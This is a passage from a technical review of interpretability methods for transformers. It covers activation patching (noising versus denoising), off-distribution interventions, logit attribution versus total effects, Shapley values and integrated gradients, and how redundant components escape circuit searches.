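The metric determines which changes count. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that must name the bigger of two animals. Parts of the model that favor common words will affect the logit difference even though they encode nothing about animals. If the dataset also includes prompts for the smaller animal, these effects cancel in an average of the signed changes, but not in an average of their absolute values. Signed averages can also hide real effects, since a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half can appear to do nothing.

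### Noising and denoising

So far, the researcher has put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is called noising. In denoising, the researcher instead runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value. The effect is then the patched output minus the corrupted output, so it is again positive when the component helped.

The two might look like the same measurement made from opposite ends. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they measure different quantities. Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ be the component's activations on each. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt with the component's corrupted activation in place. Noising then gives the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

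$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

All four runs take little compute, so a researcher can compute the interaction for any component. The names follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.

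Noising and denoising effects can differ widely, as an example from Pearl's paper shows. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin does nothing on its own, and that recovery is scored as 1 and no recovery as 0. Taking the aspirin away from the treated patient lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the noising effect of aspirin is 1. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient changes nothing, so the denoising effect is 0. The whole difference comes from the interaction between the aspirin and the treatment. Heimersheim and Nanda described such differences in networks in terms of AND structures, in which the answer needs all of several components, and OR structures, in which any one of them is enough.

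In a transformer, the treatment's other effects correspond to the bypass, which is everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without going through the component. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream the head read plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. The bypass stays clean under noising and corrupted under denoising.

If the later computation only adds the two signals, the effect of replacing the component doesn't depend on the bypass. Let $h$ be the component's output, $r$ the bypass, and $Y = c + w \cdot (r + h)$ the model's output, for some constant $c$ and fixed direction $w$. Replacing $h$ with $h'$ lowers $Y$ by $w \cdot (h - h')$ whatever the value of $r$, so the interaction is zero. It is also zero if later layers are nonlinear but process the two signals separately and add the results.

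Noising and denoising can have different effects when the output is a product. Suppose the output is one number from the component multiplied by one from the bypass. On the clean prompt these are 3 and 2, so the output is 6. On the corrupted prompt both are 1, so the output is 1. Noising the component lowers the clean output from 6 to 2, an effect of 4, while denoising it raises the corrupted output from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 2, which equals the component's change (2) times the bypass's change (1). If both changes were half as large, the interaction would be a quarter as large.

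Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for the smooth functions that transformers such as GPT-2 use. Write $\Psi$ for the map from the stream to the output, $\delta_M$ for the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ for the change in the bypass. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max_{z \in P} \lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert$$

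$P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over $P$. It measures how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction changes as the stream moves in another. The interaction can therefore be large only if the component and the bypass both change and the later computation has curvature between the directions of those changes. In six heads of GPT-2 small, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the clean and patched activations.

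### How much the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use these effects to rank heads and keep the top ones, so it matters whether noising and denoising produce the same ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two across all attention heads, with these results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
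| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Choosing a later year | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Name task | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation was lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for the name task with three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. The disagreements also involve important heads. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the head that ranked first by denoising ranked only twelfth by noising.

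Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning, which fits their bound. But the number of changed words predicts the correlation poorly. The year and agreement tasks each change a single token, yet the correlation is about half as high on the year task. Computing the interaction directly is safer than judging by how similar the prompts look.

The two measurements agree better when the prompts are very similar, but partly because the experiment no longer detects some of the components that the circuit needs. When the names trade places, one of them still repeats, and noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With three unrelated names, noising ranks head 5.5, an induction head, second.

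The interaction nearly disappears in transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from short programs. Researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. A method that ranks components correctly in these transformers may still rank them incorrectly in a trained one.

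### States that no input produces

Patching can leave the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Even when the head's replacement output comes from a real sentence, the rest of the stream comes from a different one. The objection is that we may learn little about how the network normally works from its response to such a mixture.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof that combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If a network's natural activations fill a disk of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and therefore outside the disk. This can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant,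 Han and colleagues also tested three common ways of editing activations in trained models, and in each case the edited activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

An activation outside the natural range does not necessarily make a result wrong. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix that sends the unnatural part to zero, that part does not affect the layer's output. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless for claims about the layer as a whole, but not for claims about its individual weights.

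Their example of a harmful case is a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. They add the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B, and the network then labels them A, as expected. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the new label comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. The experiment seems to confirm the expected mechanism, even though a different mechanism produced the new label for those inputs.

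Several methods can reduce the risk. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends using ordinary sentences as corrupted inputs instead of adding random noise, so that the corrupted run is at least a natural one. When the corruption only swaps the names, the name movers keep their usual attention pattern with the names reversed. Optimal ablation reduces the damage from conflicting signals, but the constant it uses may be a value that no input produces. Grant and colleagues searched for directions to patch while penalizing edits that left the natural range. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task, the distance from natural activations accounted for 73% of the variation in how well interventions carried over to new classes, which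 suggests that this distance matters in practice.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts, because an intervention that looks harmless in one context can change the output in another.

The risk also depends on whether a researcher measures a total or a direct effect. For a total effect, every layer after the patch processes the unnatural residual stream, and any of these layers may respond unusually. For a direct effect, only the final normalization and the unembedding process it. Calculating a contribution avoids the problem because it doesn't involve replacing anything.

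## When the two numbers agree, and the terms that separate them

An exact identity links a component's contribution to its total effect. It comes from writing out the final sum for the clean run and for the run with the component replaced, then subtracting one from the other.

### The identity

Let $Y$ be a logit or a logit difference, and let $S$ be the number that the final normalization divides by on the clean run. Let the fixed vector $w$ combine the mean subtraction, the gain and the unembedding, which are all linear. With $c_i$ for the output of component $i$,

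$$Y = b + \frac{1}{S}\sum_i w \cdot c_i, \qquad C_i = \frac{w \cdot c_i}{S}$$

$C_i$ is the component's contribution by direct logit attribution, and $b$ is the constant left over from the normalization's learned shift.

Now replace the output of component $k$ and let everything after it respond. The components write new vectors $c'_i$, and the divisor becomes $S'$. If we go on measuring contributions with the old divisor, so that $C'_i = w \cdot c'_i / S$, the new output is $Y' = b + (S/S')\sum_i C'_i$. Subtracting it from $Y$ gives the total effect:

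$$E = \underbrace{(C_k - C'_k)}_{\text{own change}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \text{ after } k} (C_j - C'_j)}_{\text{later components}} + \underbrace{\left(1 - \frac{S}{S'}\right)\sum_i C'_i}_{\text{normalization}}$$

Earlier components and the other heads in the same layer drop out because they write the same vectors in both runs. The middle term is negative when later components compensate for the missing component. It is positive when they depended on that component and do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this downstream breakage in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

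Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the change in a head's own contribution to a logit and the total effect on that logit. For example, if removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They divide self-repair among later heads, later MLP layers and the normalization, and find the normalization's part by subtraction. McGrath and colleagues add up only the changes in later layers, so their "compensatory effect" leaves out the normalization.

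The earlier toy model shows all the terms at once if we now let its divisor change. As before, the patch changes the head's output from (7, 0) to (2, 0), which changes the MLP's output from (−2, −1) to (0, −1). The final stream becomes (4, 1), and its root mean square falls from 5 to 2.92.

| Step | Change in the logit difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The head's contribution | 2.8 | 2.8 |
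| Contribution of the replacement itself | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Response of the MLP | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in the divisor | −0.715 | 0.485 |

The total effect is therefore about a sixth of the contribution. A three-component model exaggerates the last step, because removing one head from a real model usually changes the divisor by only a few percent.

Using the old divisor for both runs is a convention. We could instead measure each run's contributions with that run's own divisor, and the normalization term would disappear. But then the contributions of earlier components would change too, even though they wrote the same vectors, because the new divisor rescales them. Keeping the old divisor puts this rescaling into the normalization term.

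Like the sum of contributions, this is an accounting identity. It shows how much the later components changed, but explaining why they changed requires further experiments.

### Conditions for agreement

A direct effect holds every other component at its clean value, which makes the middle term zero. If the researcher also freezes the divisor, then $S' = S$ and the last term is zero. Only the component's own change is left:

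$$E_{\text{direct}} = C_k - C'_k = \frac{w \cdot (c_k - c'_k)}{S}$$

When the replacement is a vector of zeros, $C'_k = 0$ and the direct effect equals the contribution. The equality needs no assumption about how the rest of the network behaves, because the experiment prevents it from responding to the replacement.

For the *total* effect to equal the contribution, the later components must also write the same vectors when they are not held fixed. The last MLP layer meets this condition because only the normalization and the unembedding come after it. The last attention heads also meet it in models such as Pythia, where the attention heads and the MLP in a layer read the same stream in parallel. A head in the middle of the network meets it only if no later component uses its output in a way that affects the answer.

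The two numbers can also match by accident. If one later component raises the output by 0.3 after an ablation and another lowers it by 0.3, the middle term is still zero. Agreement between a contribution and a total effect therefore does not show that no later component responded. To establish that, a researcher has to check the later components one at a time.

When the replacement activation is nonzero, its own contribution, $C'_k$, is subtracted from the original one to give the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues argue that $C'_k$ is usually negligible when the replacement comes from a well-chosen unrelated prompt, because a replacement that still promoted the right answer would hardly count as an ablation. But $C'_k$ is large when the two prompts are opposites. Suppose a name mover head contributes 2.8 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If the corrupted prompt swaps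 the names, the head promotes "John" there and contributes about −2.8 to the same difference. Its direct effect is then about 5.6, twice its contribution, even though no later component has responded.

Ahmad and colleagues put all replacements on one scale, which they call the dose. Take a component that writes along a single direction, with strength $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two strengths and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing $a$ with any value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

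$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component's output unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the corrupted prompt. A dose of $\lambda$ changes the output by $(1-\lambda)/2$ times as much as a full swap does. The toy head outputs $a = 7$ on the original prompt and $a' = 2$ on the corrupted one. Replacing its output with its average of 5 is a dose of 0.2, or 40% of a full swap, while replacing it with zero is a dose of −1.8, or 140%. The full swap had a direct effect of 2.0, and multiplying that by these percentages gives the direct effects found earlier for the mean (0.8) and for zero (2.8).

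Setting a component to zero can therefore remove more than the whole difference between two prompts. Ahmad and colleagues point out that, with the usual methods, the data, rather than the researcher, determine the dose. If the component's strengths on the two prompts are similar, $\Delta$ is small, and even replacing the component with its dataset average can be a very large dose.

### The normalization term

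Suppose that nothing responds except the divisor. The sum $\sum_i C'_i$ is then the original logit, apart from the constant $b$, minus the component's own change. Write $L$ for the original logit without that constant and $\Delta C = C_k - C'_k$ for the own change. The identity becomes

$$E = \Delta C + \left(1 - \frac{S}{S'}\right)(L - \Delta C) = \left(1 - \frac{S}{S'}\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta C$$

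Rushing and Nanda derive the same formula with the opposite signs, because they subtract the clean logit from the ablated one.

Take a logit of 15, a contribution of 0.5 that the ablation removes entirely, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02:

$$E = (1 - 1.02) \times 15 + 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.30 + 0.51 = 0.21$$

A 2% change in the ratio makes the effect less than half of the contribution, because it multiplies the entire logit, which is 30 times as large as the contribution. At a ratio of about 1.034, the effect would be zero, and above that, removing a helpful component would raise the logit. If the ratio were 0.98, the effect would be 0.79, which is larger than the contribution.

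Whether the ratio is above or below one depends on the direction of the component's output. With the mean already subtracted from both vectors, removing $h$ from the stream $x$ changes its squared length to

$$\lVert x - h \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The stream gets shorter, and the ratio goes above one, whenever $2\,x \cdot h$ is greater than $\lVert h \rVert^2$. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because components often write in similar directions, especially when several favor the same token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a zero-sum relationship, in which a smaller output from one component gives all the others more weight.

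The normalization term also depends on the metric. When $Y$ is a logit difference, $L$ in the formula is that difference, not either logit. If the logits are 15 and 12, a ratio of 1.02 produces a normalization term of about −0.06 before we account for the component's own change, compared with −0.30 for the first logit alone. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference, though it helps less when the two tokens have very different logits.

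Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much freezing the divisor matters by comparing each attention head's direct logit attribution with the direct effect of removing the head while the divisor was free to change. In GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. They then replaced the model's divisors with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model to compensate. In the resulting model the gap was zero, as the proof implies. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token, so the 49% figure does not apply to logit differences.

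Under RMS normalization, changing the divisor multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the model more or less confident without changing how it ranks the tokens. Some neurons seem to work largely this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compares each neuron's effect on the model's loss when the divisor is free to change and when it is frozen. Randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference between the two, but for the paper's "entropy neurons", the effect with the divisor frozen was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. In those cases, direct logit attribution would miss most of the neuron's effect.

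### A one-line model

For the cases in which later components do respond, it helps to have a model small enough to solve by hand. McGrath and colleagues use one with a single component and a single later response:

$$\text{output} = a + f(a, \text{context})$$

Here $a$ is what the component adds to the answer, and its contribution is therefore also $a$. The function $f$ is what everything else adds, and the context is whatever else in the prompt $f$ depends on. The divisor stays fixed. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ has the total effect

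$$E = (a - a') + \big[f(a, \text{context}) - f(a', \text{context})\big]$$

which is the identity again, with the bracket as the later components' response.

If $f$ ignores $a$, the bracket is zero and the effect equals the contribution. For example, if $a = 3$ and the context supplies 2, the output is 5. Setting $a$ to zero leaves 2, so the effect is 3, the same as the contribution. If the context supplied 10 instead, the output would fall from 13 to 10 and the effect would still be 3. Noising and denoising also agree, because the effect doesn't depend on the context. In this model, contribution and total effect under zero ablation can differ only if $f$ depends on $a$.

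### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Some measures have properties of both contributions and counterfactual effects. They divide a total among the parts so that the shares add up, as contributions do, but the shares depend on what the output would be if the parts had other values.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to divide credit among a network's inputs. Let $F$ be the output, $z$ the actual values and $z'$ a set of reference values, which they call the baseline. The credit for part $i$ is

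$$\text{IG}_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(z' + t(z - z')\big)\,dt$$

The method moves all the parts together in a straight line from their reference values to their actual ones and averages the gradient along the way. The credits add up to $F(z) - F(z')$. Averaging captures changes that the gradient at the actual value can miss. Suppose the output equals $z$ until $z$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $z = 2$ the gradient is zero, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in $z$ gives a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

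A network computes later components from earlier ones, so moving them all independently would produce inconsistent combinations. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move only the input and let the network compute the hidden units at each step. A unit's credit, which they call its conductance, is the part of the output change that passes through it, and the credits within any one hidden layer add up to the whole change. Circuit researchers have adopted the idea to estimate patching effects quickly. One reason, given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), is that a single gradient on the clean run is useless when the metric is the divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions, because that gradient is zero for every component. In the version described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, the input moves along a line between the embeddings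 of the normal and counterfactual inputs.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Start with every component at its reference value and switch them to their clean values one at a time, in random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big)$$

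$N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(T)$ is the output when those in $T$ are switched on. The average therefore covers every possible state of the other components. Switching a component on last, when the rest of the network is already clean, is noising in reverse, and switching it on first is denoising. When there are only two parts, the component and the bypass, the Shapley value is halfway between the noising and denoising effects. In the earlier product example, where the factors rise from 1 and 1 to 3 and 2, the component's noising effect was 4 and its denoising effect was 2, so its Shapley value is 3. The bypass has a value of 2, and the two values sum to 5, the rise in the output from 1 to 6.

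Integrated gradients give the same answer for that product, but they can disagree with Shapley values in other cases. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because they raise both numbers in proportion and the first stays smaller throughout. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

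Shapley values also take much more computation, since the number of orders grows as $n!$. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which applies them to units inside networks, estimates them from a random sample of orders. As with patching, many of the runs can put the network in a state that no input produces.

Both methods require reference values. Integrated gradients starts its line at them, and Shapley values use them in place of components that have not yet been switched on. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different ways of representing absence give very different results, even with the same formula. In the product example, changing the reference values from ones to zeros changes the credits from 3 and 2 to 3 and 3 under either method. Where effects add, as in the toy head's direct path to the answer, there is no interaction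 to average over, so both methods give the head its direct effect, with the reference value as the replacement.

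## Redundancy: several components each sufficient for the answer

Simultaneous redundancy occurs when two components are both active on the clean run and either one would be enough to produce the answer. An everyday example is Suzy's and Billy's rocks hitting a bottle at the same time, when either rock alone would have broken it. Simultaneous redundancy differs from backup, in which a component starts contributing to the answer only after a researcher removes another.

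### Two components under a ceiling

In the simplest case, two components' values add up but the total has a ceiling:

$$Y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

On the clean run $a = b = 1$, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting either value to zero leaves a sum of 1 and doesn't change the output, so each component has an effect of 0 on its own. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, so the pair has an effect of 1.

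*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds this function into a one-layer transformer. Two attention heads each write 1 to the stream, and an MLP computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The heads' contributions depend on how the rule handles the ceiling:

| Rule | Credit to each head | Credit to the constant | Total |
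|---|---|---|---|
| Count what each head wrote, before the ceiling | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Treat the ceiling as multiplying the sum by ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Multiply each value by its gradient on the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, starting from zeros | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Use the ReLU formula and freeze the factor by which ReLU scales its input | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two formulas compute the same function, but freezing the scaling factor gives each head half of the credit in one formula and none in the other. In the ReLU version, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so its scaling factor is 0 and all the credit goes to the MLP's constant. A decomposition that traces credit back through a saturated step can therefore miss redundant components, just as ablation does.

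### Inputs that noising or denoising misses

If the corrupted run sets both values to zero, the ceiling acts as a logical OR, because one clean value is enough for an output of 1. An AND, such as $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, needs both clean values. The table compares the OR, the AND, and a plain sum by the effect of patching one input and the resulting interaction (noising minus denoising).

| Structure | Clean output | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Interaction |
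|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who patches components one at a time will miss both inputs to an OR when noising, because corrupting either one leaves the other clean and the output doesn't change. When denoising, they will miss both inputs to an AND, because restoring either one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

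Using both noising and denoising solves the problem for these small structures, but not for every combination of them. Suppose the answer needs either A and B together or C and D together. Noising A has no effect because C and D still supply the answer, and denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. The same holds for B, C and D, so neither method detects any of the four. Denoising would reveal the structure only if the researcher also patched whatever component combines A with B.

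Real heads can come close to the pure patterns. On the name task with three unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured noising and denoising effects of 0.29 and 2.58 for name mover 9.9, which resembles an OR. For induction head 5.5 the effects were 1.08 and 0.02, which resembles an AND. Restoring that head's signal on a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie does little, since the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy. They caution that different relationships between heads can produce an interaction of the same sign. The negative interaction for 9.9, for instance, could arise whether other heads were supplying the answer all along or started to do so once 9.9 was gone.

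### How much redundancy stays hidden

Mueller argues that the usual methods systematically miss redundant causes because they intervene on one component at a time. He imagines two neurons, each of which can push a later unit close to its maximum alone. Removing just one neuron barely changes the unit's activation, so a researcher who tests each in turn may conclude that neither matters.

The two neurons can have different functions. In his example, one detects geographical terms, the other detects political terms, and both activate a unit that predicts country names. They can look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would distinguish them.

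Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so missing even a few components to keep the search manageable could bias the findings. A redundant component may still have a small effect because networks are continuous, but researchers often keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, and so treat small effects as zero.

A later experiment on models that process both images and text supports Mueller's view that redundancy is usually additive. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied cases in which an image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promoted the learned answer, and removing all of them changed many predictions. For 85.5% of those predictions, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. The heads were redundant only in determining which answer ranked first,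 since removing individual heads still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Redundancy was lower in PaliGemma 3B, where no single removal was enough for 35.3% of the changed predictions and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

A metric that saturates can also make components look redundant. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference between two names, and nothing else affects it. If we consider only those two names, the correct one has a probability of 99.8%. Removing one head lowers this to 95.3%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. Removing both heads therefore reduces the probability about eleven times as much as removing one, although it reduces the logit difference exactly twice as much.

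Research on stored facts had described redundancy closer to a true OR. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported distinct sets of neurons that store the same fact, at least one of which must be active for the model to get the fact right. Each set may also store other facts, so the sets are not exact duplicates. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extended this from pairs of neurons to larger groups that can each express the fact independently.

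### Sufficient when copied, unnecessary when removed

A component can look decisive when a researcher copies its activation into another run, but unnecessary when the researcher removes it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the two tests measure different quantities.

In Khemais's model, the answer depends on whether a score is positive or negative. Component $i$ adds $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to the score on input $x$, where $\beta_i$ is fixed and the strength $\alpha_i(x)$ varies with the input. Take a donor input $x_A$ with a positive score and a receiver input $x_B$ with a negative one. Copying the component's strength from donor to receiver, or removing the component from the receiver, changes the receiver's score by

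$$\text{copying: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)], \qquad \text{removing: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of copying a component depends on how much its strength differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends only on its strength on the receiver. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other. Copying a component that is equally strong on both inputs changes nothing, even if the score depends heavily on it. If the component's strength on the receiver is zero, removing it changes nothing, but copying it from the other input may reverse the answer.

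Khemais constructs a case in which every component passes one test and fails the other. The case has three components, each with $\beta_i = 1$ and a strength of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver. The score also includes a constant of 0.5.

| Change to the receiver | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | Original |
| Copy one component from the donor | +0.5 | Reversed |
| Remove one component | −0.5 | Original |
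| Remove all three | +0.5 | Reversed |

Khemais attributes this pattern to redundancy, but nothing in the model saturates. Each removal changes the score by 0.5, so measuring the score would reveal the effect. The redundancy applies only to the final decision, as with the heads in Qwen-VL.

The theorem assumes that the score is a linear function of the stream and that the other components' outputs stay the same. Khemais removes a component by deleting a few directions from its weights. For a single component, this gives the same result as deleting those directions from its activation on each run.

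Khemais also tested the prediction on a small transformer that looks up values by key, where a marker indicates whether the prompt shows the key itself or a stand-in. Copying one MLP layer's output between the two formats reversed 85% of the answers. Deleting the relevant directions from the weights feeding the same site left 57% of the answers in the receiver's format correct. The layer was therefore sufficient to change most answers but unnecessary for most of them. Because the deletion still caused errors on 43% of inputs, this is a milder case than the one in the table.

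### Removing components together

Removing several components at once can reveal redundancy that single removals hide. Let $Y(S)$ be the output on the clean prompt with every component in the set $S$ patched, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the output with none patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of a pair as

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

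The cross-interaction is the pair's joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects. It also equals the increase in either component's effect when the other is removed. It is +1 for the OR and −1 for the AND. The interactions in the earlier table have the opposite signs because they subtract in the opposite order, taking a component's effect when the other is clean minus its effect when the other is corrupted.

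Two early MLP layers in GPT-2 small are partially redundant on the task of choosing a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. A search that ablates one component at a time would find either layer but understate their combined effect.

On the name task, all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had negative cross-interactions. This fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads use information from the earlier ones. But a positive cross-interaction suggests redundancy only if both components help. Head 10.7 works against the correct name, and its effect went from −1.25 to −0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 was absent. The cross-interaction is +0.63 because 10.7 did less without 8.6,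 not because it compensated for the loss.

For a larger set $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C}\big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{M\})\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

Testing every pair of components can miss redundancy. If three components each add 1 to an output capped at 1, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and the output falls only when all three are removed. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, but not all of their roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

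*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relates the smallest circuit to "blocking sets", groups of components whose alteration breaks any circuit that leaves them out. When adding components never makes a circuit less faithful, the smallest circuit is the smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set. For an OR of two inputs, the blocking set is the pair, so either input is enough to complete the circuit. For an AND, each input is a blocking set by itself, so the circuit needs both. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

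Researchers can sample the combinations instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into components and requires any subset containing the important ones to reproduce the output. It tests this on random combinations and on combinations optimized to maximize the error. Even this demanding test doesn't require both inputs to an OR to be counted as important, because keeping one of them preserves the output whether or not the other is present.

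A researcher who already knows what information the components share can skip the search and remove that information from all of them. In a model with an unusual feed-forward layer, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, but ablating a whole block did more damage than ablating each of its parts separately did in total. The paper recommends ablating a feature's direction, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it.

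### What practical searches recover

Automated searches usually work on edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and permanently removes any whose removal has little effect. At an OR, it removes the first input it tests. The second input then matters, so the search keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which input is kept. In the toy transformer from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, the greedy method kept one head and a gradient-based method kept neither, because the gradient is zero where the function is flat.

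*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss follows from what the searches optimize. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output includes every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. If the search instead looks for the circuit whose removal does the most damage, the smallest solution includes every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate.

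They therefore run each search in both directions, which takes roughly twice the computation. They label edges that only denoising finds as OR edges, edges that only noising finds as AND edges, and edges that both find as additive. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are similar in size, since otherwise many additive edges are mislabeled.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges. The combined circuits also varied less with the random seed. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with the greedy method and 90 fewer with a method that learns which edges to keep. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits reproduced the model's behavior no better than the noising-only ones.

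They also report that removing one OR edge changes the output little, but their labeling method nearly guarantees this. The sources of the edges are more informative. Almost all the OR edges into a given component came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND edges tended to come from heads with different roles. Additive edges had much larger effects on the output than OR or AND edges.

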